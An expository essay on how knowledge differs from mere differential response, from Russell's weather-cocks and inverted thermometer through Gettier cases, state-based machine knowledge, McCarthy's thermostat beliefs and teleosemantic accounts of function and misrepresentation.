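# Responding to a Feature and Knowing It, from Russell to Tracking Accounts of Knowledge

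## Russell on why responding to a thing is not knowing it

Epistemology, the study of knowledge, has to distinguish knowing about a thing from merely reacting to it. Iron moves towards a magnet and lies still without one, and the mercury in a thermometer rises as the day warms. Hardly anyone thinks that the iron knows about the magnet or the mercury about the weather, yet a person who knows that a magnet is near will also behave differently because of it. In *The Analysis of Mind*, a course of lectures published in 1921, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) asked what the person has that the iron lacks. Using iron as his example, he called an object "sensitive" to a feature of its surroundings if it behaves differently depending on whether the feature is present. "Sensitivity" now also has a stricter meaning in epistemology, so *differential response* is a safer name for what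 the iron does.

Russell followed the definition with a sentence denying both that differential response amounts to knowledge and that knowing a fact beyond the senses is differential response to that fact. The two denials rest on separate arguments. To explain what knowledge requires beyond differential response, some later philosophers have appealed to a state's function, or to what the believer would have believed had the facts been different, while others insist on concepts and reasons.

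Russell came to the matter from animal psychology. Hatfield (2022) recounts in *Russell and Behaviorism* that while in prison in 1918, Russell read a good deal of American psychology, including work by John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism. Watson wanted a science that replaced terms like "consciousness" and "mind" with stimulus, response and habit. Russell admired this programme but never fully accepted it. He thought people plainly have mental images, which Watson denied. In "Truth and Falsehood", Lecture XIII of his book, Russell begins by examining how much of knowledge the programme can explain, and he warns at the outset that it cannot explain all of it.

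### Accuracy

If we observe a man from outside, as we would an instrument, and ignore his beliefs, two characteristics of his responses will lead us to credit him with knowledge. Russell calls them accuracy and appropriateness. They can conflict. A man with a tiger behind him would respond more accurately if he turned round for a proper look, but the appropriate response is to run.

Russell begins with accuracy, which he illustrates with two schoolboys and two weather-cocks. The first boy correctly answers "four" when asked what twice two is, but he gives the same answer for twice three, twice four and twice five, so we conclude that he knows nothing about it. He is like a weather-cock that always points north-east. Someone who first saw it on a cold March day would think it an excellent instrument, but would begin to doubt it on the first warm day of spring. The second boy also starts with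 "four", but when asked the same question every morning he answers five, six or seven at random, so his first answer was luck. He is like a weather-cock that keeps spinning while the wind holds steady.

An accurate instrument avoids both failings, which gives Russell his two clauses:

(a) it responds differently to stimuli that differ in a relevant way;
(b) it responds in the same way to stimuli that do not differ in any relevant way.

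Russell's definition of accuracy depends on what counts as "relevant". For a weather-cock, the direction of the wind is relevant but its strength is not. For the boy, the meaning of the question is relevant, but not the loudness of the voice or whether father or schoolmaster is asking. Russell says that what is relevant depends on the nature and purpose of the instrument, so his definition of accuracy already involves purpose before he introduces appropriateness. The weather-cock's purpose is that of the people who put it on the roof.

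Machines can be perfectly accurate in this sense. Russell's example is a calculating machine that multiplies 34521 by 19987 without hesitation. People do not say that the machine knows the answer, he explains, because it has no purpose of its own in giving it, such as a wish to impress anybody. The machine does serve somebody's purpose, as the weather-cock does. That person's purpose is enough to settle which differences are relevant, but on Russell's view it is not enough for knowledge. He held a similar view for the rest of his life. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he granted that calculating machines are in some ways more intelligent than any human being, but he declined to campaign for giving them the vote because he did not believe that they feel pleasure or its opposite.

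Russell then turns to an example that doesn't involve questions and answers, the carrier pigeon. When the pigeon flies home, we say that it knows the way. If it had landed somewhere by chance, we would not say that it knew the way there, just as we don't say that a stone rolling down a hill knows how to reach the valley. Unlike the stone, the pigeon that flies home was trying to get where it arrived.

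### The inverted thermometer

These examples suggest that purpose matters. Russell also argues that knowledge requires something beyond accuracy. A thermometer that goes down in warm weather and up in cold may be as accurate as the usual kind, because each temperature still always produces its own distinct reading. Similarly, if one person believes only truths and another believes exactly what the first disbelieves, the second believes only falsehoods. But the second responds to the world just as finely as the first, so accuracy gives no ground for preferring one to the other.

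The argument generalises. If *r(s)* is an instrument's response to the stimulus *s*, clause (a) requires that relevantly different stimuli get different responses, and clause (b) requires that *r(s)* depend only on the relevant features of *s*. If we take any instrument that meets both clauses and swap its responses one for one, so that whatever used to produce the first response now produces the second, and so on, the altered instrument still meets both. By this standard, a boy who always answers "five" to twice two and "seven" to twice three is as accurate as the best pupil in the class. No condition of this kind can pick out the *right* response, however fine the discriminations it requires.

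The thermometer can be corrected by reprinting its scale upside down, because its readings are right or wrong only by the convention of the people who read them. A person who always believes falsely has no such scale, and his case is odder than Russell suggests. If *p* is true and *q* is false, then "*p* and *q*" is false, so he believes it, but he does not believe *p*. He therefore accepts a conjunction while rejecting one of its parts, which seems mad, though he becomes entirely sane if we take his yes for a no. An observer therefore needs some reason to call his state belief and not disbelief, and the obvious place to look is his actions. If he steps onto thin ice when he is in the state we were calling "believing that it will bear him", he will soon be in the water, which fits Russell's remark that the man who always believed falsely "would quickly come to a bad end".

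This is why Russell says that accuracy needs to be reinforced by appropriateness, meaning suitability for realising one's purpose. This applies even to answering questions, since a witness who means to deceive shows that he knows the truth by giving false answers. Russell requires only that the general type of response be suitable, not every single response, and he admits that it is hard to state the right proportion of accuracy and appropriateness.

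The argument shows that there must be a standard of correctness which differential response does not supply. It takes a further step to say that purpose supplies it, and how much that step achieves depends on what a purpose is. Russell could not appeal to an inner aim, since he was viewing the man from outside. Earlier in the book, he had defined desire as a pattern of behaviour. As Hatfield explains, discomfort on this account is a property of a sensation or other mental occurrence, and it sets off movements that tend to bring about a more or less definite change and ceases when that change occurs. Pleasure sets off either no movement or only movements that prolong it. Russell credited these definitions to the animal psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose own versions do not mention mental occurrences. A purpose is then roughly whatever state of affairs ends a bout of restlessness.

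*Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (Griffin, 2015) describes Russell's theory of desire as open to a seemingly overwhelming objection, which Ludwig Wittgenstein apparently stated first and Anthony Kenny later sharpened. In Wittgenstein's example, a man wants an apple and gets punched in the stomach. The punch takes away his appetite and his restlessness stops, so according to the theory he wanted the punch. Griffin adds that Russell had used essentially the same argument against William James before changing his own view of the nature of mind. The objection also affects Russell's account of knowledge. If whatever quiets a desire satisfies it, then a hungry man who accidentally walks into a fist has responded appropriately to his hunger, and appropriateness no longer distinguishes knowledge from accident. Later accounts of function determine what a state is for by selection, learning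 or design, rather than by whatever happens to stop the restlessness.

### The calendar

Russell's other argument concerns facts beyond the senses and does not depend on purpose. A bird flying through a wood avoids the branches, and what it knows is roughly what stimulates its eyes. In more advanced knowledge, the stimulus and the fact known differ. When you look in a calendar and find that Easter will be early next year, the stimulus is a page of print. It cannot be Easter itself, which is months away, because the response would then precede its own cause. An abstract fact, such as that twice two is four, has no date at all, so it is not the stimulus either.

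Past events are a harder case because they do have effects. Russell distinguishes two sorts of cause for a habit, the occurrences that formed it and the occurrence that now triggers it. If you drop a weight on your toe and swear, the weight triggers the swearing, but you learned the words from other people. He thinks most knowledge is habit of this sort. When asked when he was born, he answers correctly, but his birth is not the stimulus, and it would be strained to call the answer a delayed response to it. When he remembers an event, however, the event helped to form the habit, so it is an indirect cause of the remembering. Russell sets this causal link aside as irrelevant. The fact known is sometimes an indispensable part of the cause of the knowledge and sometimes no part of it, so being caused by the fact cannot be what makes a response knowledge.

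Russell's argument rules out defining knowledge as the sort of response to a fact that iron makes to a magnet. It does not separate people from instruments, and Russell did not claim that it did. He remarks that a barometer, which responds to the present air pressure and predicts tomorrow's weather, might be said, in a sense, to know the future.

The argument still has a gap, because Russell defined being "sensitive" to a feature as behaving differently according to whether the feature is present, and that definition does not mention causes. The printer of a calendar works out the date of Easter from the church's rule, which goes by the full moon in spring, and the same rule settles when people will keep the feast. Had the rule put Easter late, the calendar would have too, and you would have believed that it was late. Your response therefore varies with the date of Easter through a common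 source, although Easter itself does not cause it. To reach his conclusion, Russell must be thinking of the iron, which moves *because of* the magnet. On the looser definition he wrote down, a person can respond differentially to next year's Easter, so the second denial is too strong. It holds up best for arithmetic, because "twice two is four" is never absent and so nothing could behave differently in its absence.

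### What changed by 1927

Russell's next full treatment came in *An Outline of Philosophy* (1927), but his encyclopaedia article *Theory of Knowledge* (1926) already treats belief as a characteristic of behaviour. A man who walks to a friend's house by the usual route and finds that the friend has moved will say "I thought he was still living here", though very likely no such thought crossed his mind. A dog that hears the gong and runs to the dining-room is responding in a way that suits the dinner, not the noise that is a sign of it. This is the same gap as the one between calendar and Easter, and Russell now has a mechanism for it. When an animal has met two stimuli together often enough, either one tends to call out the response that belonged to the other. Machines in his day did not learn this way. If someone struck a match in front of a chocolate machine every time they put in a penny,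 after a year the machine would still not release chocolate for the match alone.

Chapter V of the *Outline* makes that law the main difference between perceiving and merely responding. Photographic plates, barometers, thermometers and galvanometers all respond to things, often more sensitively than any sense organ, and in a metaphorical sense they perceive them. A living body does more than respond, because association keeps changing its responses.

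The chapter also discusses windows. A bird in a wood does not bump into the branches, but in a room it bumps into the window; it perceives the branches and not the glass. We know from touch that window-frames usually have glass in them, so we treat the frame as if we could see the pane. We may do the same when there is no pane. If this can happen, Russell concludes, we do not perceive the glass, because our reaction is the same with or without it. (Tinted or dirty glass is different, since someone used to windows can then tell a full frame from an empty one.) The same book describes a pike that fails this test, though Russell does not connect the two cases. The pike spent six weeks striking its nose against a glass partition with minnows on the far side, and then gave up. When the experimenters removed the partition, it still left the minnows alone.

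The window test is a test of perceiving. Russell asks whether we perceive the glass or "merely know that it is there", so he seems to accept that a man could know of the pane and still fail the test. The test also depends on what *can* happen, whereas the general criterion he offers a few pages later depends on what does happen. According to that criterion, we may say that a man perceives a feature if, over a period such as a day, there is some bodily act that he performs whenever the feature is present and at no other time. Russell offers this as sufficient for perception, but not as necessary. But on a day when the wind blows steadily from the north-east, a weather-cock rusted at north-east points that way whenever the wind does and at no other time, because the wind never changes that day. A man who behaved like that weather-cock would meet the general criterion but fail the window test.

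In Chapter VIII, Russell makes a concession he had refused in 1921. Looked at purely as behaviour, he says, knowledge exists in some degree wherever a characteristic reaction follows a certain kind of stimulus and does not occur without it. In that sense a thermometer "knows" the temperature and a compass "knows" the direction of magnetic north. He calls this "the germ out of which knowledge in the usual sense has grown".

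Anything more advanced requires learning. A rat that has learned a maze knows the way out, and a boy who has learned certain verbal reactions knows his multiplication table. Russell sees no important difference between them. He first says that such a creature reacts to its own advantage in a way it could not before, but he then replaces advantage with desire. On his final definition, a response shows knowledge if it leads by the quickest or easiest route to what the creature desires. It follows that no knowledge is purely contemplative, and that the same facts can leave a man knowing or ignorant depending on his purpose. On a bus in Whitehall, Russell's neighbour asked what a certain building was. When he heard that it was the Foreign Office, he objected that he had thought the Foreign Office was in Downing Street. He turned out to have been a British consul in South America, and he knew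 where the office was well enough to post a letter there but not to walk there. We also have to settle what someone desires before we can infer what he knows from his behaviour. A man who avoids arsenic may know that it is poison, or he may want to die and have heard that it is good medicine.

The difference between the books is fairly narrow. Differential response, which Russell did not count as knowledge in 1921, became its lowest degree in 1927. Part of this change was only a decision about where on a continuous scale to start using the word. In 1921 accuracy and purpose together make up what an observer can recognise as knowledge. The 1927 account keeps purpose, now called desire, but also requires learning for every kind of knowledge above the lowest. The earlier account did not require it, though Russell had already called most knowledge habit. The inverted thermometer now "knows" the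 temperature as well as the ordinary one does, and the old argument applies only to higher degrees of knowledge. Russell neither repeats the calendar argument in the chapter nor withdraws it. He later abandoned the generous use of the word, writing in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) that no one would say the thermometer "knows" when it is cold.

Requiring learning and desire does not fix the new definition. If a rat trained always to turn left is put hungry into a new maze where the food happens to be on the left, it will reach the food by the shortest route. The rat has learned something and wants the food, but it surely doesn't know the way. It was lucky, like the boy at his first breakfast.

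*From Knowledge by Acquaintance to Knowledge by Causation* (2006), a chapter on Russell's theory of knowledge, credits him with a new conception of epistemology, from 1921 onwards, that was too far ahead of its time for many to appreciate. One theme it finds there is the dispute between internalists and externalists. Externalists hold that a belief can count as knowledge because of how it is connected with the world, whether or not the believer can tell that the connection holds. The window passage supports the chapter's claim better than the thermometer example does.

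### The weather-cock on a day of north-east wind

Later philosophers describe luck like the rat's in terms that Russell did not have in 1921, and his weather-cock can introduce those terms. A farmer new to the district looks up at the weather-cock when the wind is in the north-east. The arrow points north-east, so she believes that the wind is in the north-east.

The farmer believes a *proposition*, which is something true or false that speakers of different languages can share, so a German farmer may believe the same one. To *believe* a proposition is to take it to be true. The farmer's case fits either of two accounts Russell gave of belief. In 1921 he analysed it as a feeling of assent, memory or expectation attached to a content made up of images or words, and by 1926 he was treating it as a habit of behaviour.

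A condition is *necessary* for knowledge if nobody knows without meeting it, and *sufficient* if everybody who meets it knows. Truth is necessary, since the farmer could not know that the wind was in the north-east if it were in the south. The inverted thermometer shows that differential response is not sufficient, and the calendar shows that a causal response to the fact known is not necessary. The boy's lucky first answer shows that true belief is not sufficient. The traditional remedy was to add justification, the requirement that the believer have good reason for what she believes, but justified true belief is not sufficient either. The farmer's true belief is justified, because weather-cocks are generally reliable, this one looks sound, and nobody has told her about the rust. She still does not know which way the wind blows, because the weather-cock would have misled her on almost any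 other day.

Philosophers call this a *Gettier case*, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper described two situations in which someone has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. Russell had come close to this in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where he described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. But he used the example only to show that true belief is not always knowledge, and did not ask whether the man was justified.

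The important phrase is "would have misled her", which belongs to a *counterfactual conditional*, a statement of what would be so if something were otherwise. The ordinary "if … then" of elementary logic won't do here, because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. "If the wind is in the south, the arrow points south" is then true of the rusted weather-cock today, just as it is of one that turns, merely because the wind is not in the south.

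Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, working around 1970, supplied the rule that most later writers use to judge conditionals of the form "if *p* were so, *q* would be so". The rule uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might have been. The conditional is true if *q* holds in all the nearest worlds in which *p* holds, meaning those that otherwise resemble the actual world as closely as possible. For the farmer, let *p* be that the wind is in the south. In the nearest such worlds, the wind has shifted but the pivot is still rusty. Worlds in which somebody also oiled the pivot last week are further away because they differ from ours in another respect. The arrow would therefore still point north-east, and the farmer would still believe that the wind was in the north-east. If the weather-cock had been working, the same shift of wind would have changed both the arrow and her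 belief to south. The working and rusted weather-cocks point the same way today, so we can distinguish them only by where they would point if the wind were different. Epistemologists now use the term "sensitivity condition" for the requirement that she would not hold her belief if it were false.

The spinning weather-cock fails in another way. It may happen to point north-east when she looks, but had she looked a second later, with the wind unchanged, it would have pointed somewhere else. Russell's two clauses resemble two counterfactual conditions, one about what would happen if the fact were different and one about what would happen if the fact stayed the same but some minor detail changed.

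Adding a condition to the first half of one of these conditionals can make it false, whereas in elementary logic a true conditional stays true whatever one adds there. A sound weather-cock would point south if the wind were in the south, but it would not if the wind were in the south and a boy had wired it to the chimney. Both claims can be true because the second concerns different possible worlds.

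The rule does not specify how closely, or in which respects, a world must resemble ours to count as near, and people judge hard cases differently. It also fails entirely when *p* could not have been true. For example, there is no world in which twice two is not four. Lewis counted every conditional with an impossible first half as true, because no world could refute it. "If twice two were not four, the boy would not say 'four'" therefore counts as true, even of the boy who says "four" to everything.

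## Information carried by a state, and the function that puts it to use

By 1940 Russell thought no one would say a thermometer "knows" when it is cold. In the 1980s computer scientists began saying something very close to this, and they defined exactly what they meant.

Anyone who designs a network of machines will want rules like "do not delete the file until you know that the other machine has a copy", and so has to say when a machine knows such a thing. The usual answer in artificial intelligence was that a machine knows a fact if its memory holds a sentence expressing the fact, or sentences from which the machine can derive one. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics*, found this view very limited. He proposed studying how the machine's state correlates with the state of its environment over time, and called this the situated-automata approach.

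### The state-based definition

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe a whole system at a given moment by listing the state of the environment and the state of each machine in it. Call such a description a situation. The definition then runs:

A machine in state *s* knows *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in *s*.

Suppose a thermostat's display shows either "low" or "normal". It shows "low" when the room is below 18 degrees, but also when the battery is flat. The room may or may not be below 18 degrees, and the battery may or may not be flat, so there are four possible situations.

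| Room | Battery | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| below 18 degrees | good | low |
| below 18 degrees | flat | low |
| 18 degrees or above | good | normal |
| 18 degrees or above | flat | low |

The thermostat reads "low" in three of the four rows. In all three, the room is below 18 degrees or the battery is flat, so a thermostat reading "low" knows that at least one of these is true. It does not know that the room is below 18 degrees, even when it is, because it also reads "low" when the room is warm and the battery is flat. It does not know that the battery is flat either, because it also reads "low" when the room is cold and the battery is good. Only one row has the reading "normal", so a thermostat with that reading knows both that the room is warm enough and that the battery is good.

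Whether a state amounts to knowledge depends on which situations count as possible. If the owner always changes the battery every month, we can strike out the rows with a flat battery, and a reading of "low" becomes knowledge that the room is cold, though nothing inside the thermostat has changed. Fagin and colleagues give an example in which a machine learns something that nobody told it. Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. When the message arrives, Bob knows that the line is up, because he could not have received it otherwise. Alice does not know this, because she has had no answer.

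There are good reasons for calling this knowledge. The actual situation is always one of those in which the machine is in its present state, so whatever the machine knows is true. The definition also excludes being right by luck. A rusted weather-cock is in the same state whatever the wind does, so it knows nothing about the wind, even on a day when it happens to point the right way. The definition also handles the calendar, since the date of Easter need not cause the print on the page, as long as the print never reads "early" when Easter is late.

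Engineers can also build machines that have knowledge in this sense. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that such knowledge obeys the standard logic of knowledge without the machine storing any formulas. Their later report, *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), describes a programming language called Ruler. The programmer writes down how the environment behaves and which conditions the machine should track. Ruler then produces a circuit that updates its state in a fixed time at every clock tick, so that its states keep matching those conditions. A moving robot often doesn't have time to work out where it is from stored sentences, and a robot built this way doesn't need to, because the sentences are in the programmer's description rather than in the robot.

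### Knowing too much

On this account, such a machine knows too much. The thermostat knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation in which the thermostat is in its present state. If *q* is true wherever *p* is, then *q* is also true in all those situations, so the thermostat knows *q* too. It therefore knows every consequence of anything it knows, even if the proof is long. A necessary truth holds in every situation, so the thermostat also knows every necessary truth, including the answer to Russell's sum (34521 times 19987 is 689,971,227). The same would be true of a thermostat with a flat battery, or of a brick.

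Unlike most people, it also always knows whether it knows something. Whether it knows *p* depends only on its state, and its state is the same in all the situations we are comparing. So if it knows *p*, it knows that it does, and if it doesn't know whether the room is cold, it knows that too.

Fagin and colleagues would not be troubled by this. They call their notion of knowledge external, meaning that the designer reasons with it and the machine cannot use it to answer questions. That is a fair defence of the definition as a tool, but it gives up most of what made the definition interesting as an answer to Russell. A pupil who knows the rules of multiplication but can't yet do the sum lacks something he will have in ten minutes, and the definition does not account for what he gains.

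Under the state-based definition, the inverted thermometer knows exactly as much as the ordinary one. The definition depends only on which situations share a state, and consistently swapping the states doesn't change that grouping. Russell used this case to show that accuracy requires an outside standard of right and wrong. A defender of the definition can reply that it needs no such standard, because the information a state carries is never false. On this view, if a man says "it will bear me" when and only when the ice is too thin, his state carries the information that the ice is too thin, and we have merely mistranslated him.

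But then no machine is ever mistaken. Suppose a flat battery makes a thermostat read "low" in a warm room. The thermostat has made no error, because all it knew from that reading was that the room was cold *or* the battery was flat, which is true, yet its owner will say that it is wrong about the temperature.

Adding probability to the theory does not solve the problem of error. As Rosenschein and Kaelbling report, Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, extended the theory to machines whose states correlate with conditions only most of the time. A thermostat could then carry the information that the room is probably cold, even though a flat battery could make its reading wrong. But a condition that is highly probable given the state of one component may be highly improbable given the states of the others, as when the display reads "low" and a warning light for the battery is on.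 To deal with this, they had the designer set bounds on how far further information could shift a probability. The problem of error remains because, given a reading of "low", "the room is cold" may be very probable, but "the room is cold or the battery is flat" is more probable still, so the probabilities do not single out "the room is cold" as the content of the reading.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

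John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, was willing to call thermostats mistaken. According to McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us to understand the machine or repair it. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He allows it three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about its beliefs and no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. (On the state-based definition it knows perfectly well who won, unless the designer counts a French victory among the possible situations.)

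McCarthy chose thermostats partly to provoke people, and he admitted that we can understand them without mentioning beliefs. He argued that thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, but the same three beliefs and goal fit them all, so describing them in terms of belief captures something that the wiring diagrams leave out. When it was too hot upstairs in his own house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

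To limit such ascriptions, he listed criteria for judging which set of beliefs fits a machine best. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change reasonably as information comes in. The machine's actions should be ones that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Other things being equal, we should ascribe as few beliefs as we can, which is why we ascribe none to a stone that never changes or does anything.

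In 1980 the philosopher John Searle replied that a theory of mind ought to explain how minds differ from thermostats, and that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs fails to do this. McCarthy could answer that he had kept a difference of degree. If I tell you that your guest believes the room is too cold, you can expect her to fetch a jumper or ask about the window, but if I tell you the same about the thermostat, you can expect only a signal to the furnace. It is therefore doubtful that the two ascriptions express the same information, which matters by McCarthy's own test.

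McCarthy's most revealing example is a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help us repair it. He justifies this on the grounds that we may distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. That seems right, but since the parts are the same either way, they make up a broken control system only because their function is to control the temperature.

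### A casing, a rock and a sunken ship

One could still hope to find knowledge in the physical facts without asking what anything is for. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts by an independent researcher, asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. Among the answers he considers is that the region gains *mutual information* with its surroundings. The entropy *H*(*X*) of a quantity *X* measures how uncertain *X* is, in bits. If *X* has possible values with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which makes a fair coin worth one bit. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is

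*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*),

where *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero if neither tells us anything about the other. Suppose that the room is below 18 degrees half the time and that the battery is flat a tenth of the time, independently. The thermostat's reading then has about 0.76 bits of mutual information with whether the room is cold, out of a possible one. This is more generous than the all-or-nothing definition, which denied that a thermostat reading "low" knew the room to be cold. It is just as indifferent to inversion.

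Flint imagines a shipping container in which a computer with a camera looks for an object and stores its position. As it does so, its mutual information with the container rises, as a measure of knowledge should. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's casing, where each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond, so in time the casing too carries information about where the object is. It would be odd to credit the casing with the computer's knowledge. Mutual information also fails as a measure of self-knowledge. A computer that examines its own processor under a microscope and draws the circuit is surely learning something, but its mutual information with itself can't rise, because anything, even a rock, has complete mutual information with itself from the start.

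The rock is the weaker of these two examples because it has no part that plays the role of the computer's memory. In the computer, we could measure the mutual information between the memory and the processor, which increases as the drawing proceeds. The casing is harder to dismiss. Heat and stray light would blur the imprint, but this only makes the information faint and hard to extract, and the definition doesn't require the information to be easy to extract.

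Flint then tried counting only differences at a level such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory, which excludes the casing. By this measure, a video camera that never stops recording would accumulate much more knowledge than a human, though the human is far better at modelling the world and acting on those models, as Rohin Shah summarised in a comment on Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021).

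The next repair, in Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), brings in action. Flint proposed to measure how much an agent knows about its surroundings by how much worse it does when they are suddenly switched than if they had been that way all along. Suppose two go-karts are approaching a right-hand bend. One has a camera and plans its turn, while the other drives straight on until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself. If we could stop the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one, the first kart would take it worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, because it has already begun to commit itself. The second would bump its way round exactly as it would have done anyway. Adding a hard drive that records everything wouldn't change how the second kart drives, so it rightly gets no credit for the recording under this test.

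This test gives the wrong result when a ship's crew accurately map a coastline but the ship sinks before anybody uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this test no knowledge accumulated on board, even though any visitor could have watched it accumulating.

The commenter duck_master replied to Flint that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, as long as we specify the level at which we describe the object. On this view, a rock described particle by particle knows about human affairs, because light from the Earth has left traces on it, while the same rock described as an ordinary lump knows roughly what it is made of and not much else. Flint accepted that one could extract such facts from a rock, but he was looking for information that is ready for use. He would not much mind if his robot vacuum cleaner had stored some videos of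 people, but he might want to switch it off if it had worked out a theory of human psychology. He called this ready-to-use information knowledge, while admitting that this might stretch the word.

They disagree partly about the word, and duck_master may use it that way, much as Russell did in 1927 when he said that a thermometer "knows" the temperature. But this usage does not explain error. The traces on the rock can't be wrong about us, whereas the map could have been wrong about the coast by showing a bay where there was a headland. That would be true even if the ship had sunk just after the map was drawn.

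### What a state is for

The map could have been wrong because people draw maps to steer by, which gives it the *function* of matching the coast. It would have that function even if nobody ever used it. The imprint on the computer's casing has no function, since nobody put it there for a purpose and the casing does not exist because of it.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that living things have functions in much the same sense as things people make, although nobody intended them. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise, so pumping is the heart's function. It remains the function of a heart that has stopped, which is why we say that something is wrong with that heart.

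The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that knowledge is belief produced by information. He then had to explain how a state that carries information could ever be false. He used the example of certain aquatic bacteria that do badly in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, align them with the Earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards towards the north in the northern hemisphere. A bacterium that swims north along the field there therefore moves down, away from the surface and towards the mud, where there is little oxygen.

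For many generations, the magnet pulled bacteria towards water low in oxygen, and those that followed the pull survived because it led them there. That is why there are bacteria with such magnets today, and so leading them to safe water is what the magnet is for. Like the heart, the magnet keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. If somebody moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes the other way, the magnet will pull it up towards the surface, and it may well die. The magnet is then pointing to safe water where there is none. We can call this a mistake without consulting anybody's wishes or translating anything.

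On the state-based definition there would be no mistake. If we count the journey south among the possible situations, the pull only ever carried the information that either safe water lay that way or the bacterium had changed hemispheres. Function narrows this to safe water, because only the link to safe water explains why the magnet is there. Similarly, the thermostat's function is to respond to cold rooms and not to flat batteries, because that is what people built it to do.

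Southern bacteria have reversed magnets, so they swim south, which takes them down. The northern and southern bacteria are like Russell's two thermometers, which are equally accurate. Neither kind is wrong in its own hemisphere, because its ancestors did well there with the same kind of magnet. Russell relied on purpose for the standard of correctness, and a history of selection seems to supply that standard better than the restlessness he used. A punch in the stomach may end hunger, but that is not hunger's purpose, because hunger was selected for getting our ancestors to eat.

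In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied on learning more than on ancestry. A jay eats a monarch butterfly that has fed on poisonous milkweed, gets sick, and avoids monarchs from then on. Some state of the jay's brain responded to the butterfly's markings before that meal but did not control what the jay did. It now controls the jay's behavior because of what it indicated on that occasion. Dretske held that this is how an internal state gets the function of indicating something, and so becomes a representation that can be false. He did not think inherited wiring was enough for belief. Selection explains why there are bacteria that swim north, he thought, but not why a particular bacterium, born with that wiring, does so. A thermostat gets its function from the people who install it, so what its states mean depends on their purposes. Dretske therefore agrees with Russell about calculating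 machines and disagrees with McCarthy.

### What the frog's eye is for

People can agree that a state has a function more easily than they can say what the function is. Dretske himself saw this difficulty with the bacteria. The magnet's function could be to find water low in oxygen or to find magnetic north. If it is to find north, the bacterium that we carried to the southern hemisphere has made no mistake, because its magnet is working perfectly even though north now leads to oxygen-rich water.

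The standard example is the frog, which snaps at flies but also at small lead pellets flicked past it. Certain cells in its visual system respond to any small, dark, moving thing. The frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly if its state means "fly", but it has seen the pellet correctly if its state means only "small, dark, moving thing". The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection cannot settle which of these the state means. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things within reach were flies, so a frog that snapped at flies would have caught the same meals and left as many offspring as one that snapped at small, dark, moving things.

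One reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew with a child's toy. Balls of different sizes fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them *for* being small. Similarly, the frogs that prospered did so because what they swallowed was nourishing, not because it was dark. This helps because selection is a causal process, and not every property of a fly plays a part in it. But more than one does, since the frog snapped because the fly was small and dark, and survived because the fly was food.

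Millikan replied that the state's meaning depends on whatever *uses* the state. The frog's tongue and stomach do their job only if there is food where the tongue lands, so the state means "food there" and misrepresents a pellet. The philosopher Karen Neander looked instead at the cells that *produce* the state. Biologists who explain how a frog sees say that these cells detect small, dark, moving things, and that a cell has malfunctioned when it fails to do this. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though it isn't food, while a frog with damaged cells might misperceive. Daniel Dennett thought that we should stop looking for a single answer. He described a vending machine, built to take American quarters, that is shipped to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. He thought that whether the machine is now making mistakes depends only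 on what the people around it want it to do, and that evolution settles the frog's case no more exactly.

Of these replies, Millikan's makes the fullest use of the idea of function, but it implies that a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a sick fly with no nourishment in it, even if its eyes are working perfectly. Neander's avoids this and fits what biologists say. However, it cannot explain why the bacterium's journey south was an error, unless we say that the error was in where it went and not in what its magnet indicated. Dennett may well be right that nothing about a creature as simple as a frog decides between these replies. Dretske suggested that the question is easier to settle for more complex creatures. An animal that can recognise the same thing by sight, smell and sound, and can learn new signs of it, has a state that corresponds to the thing itself and not to any one way it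 appears.

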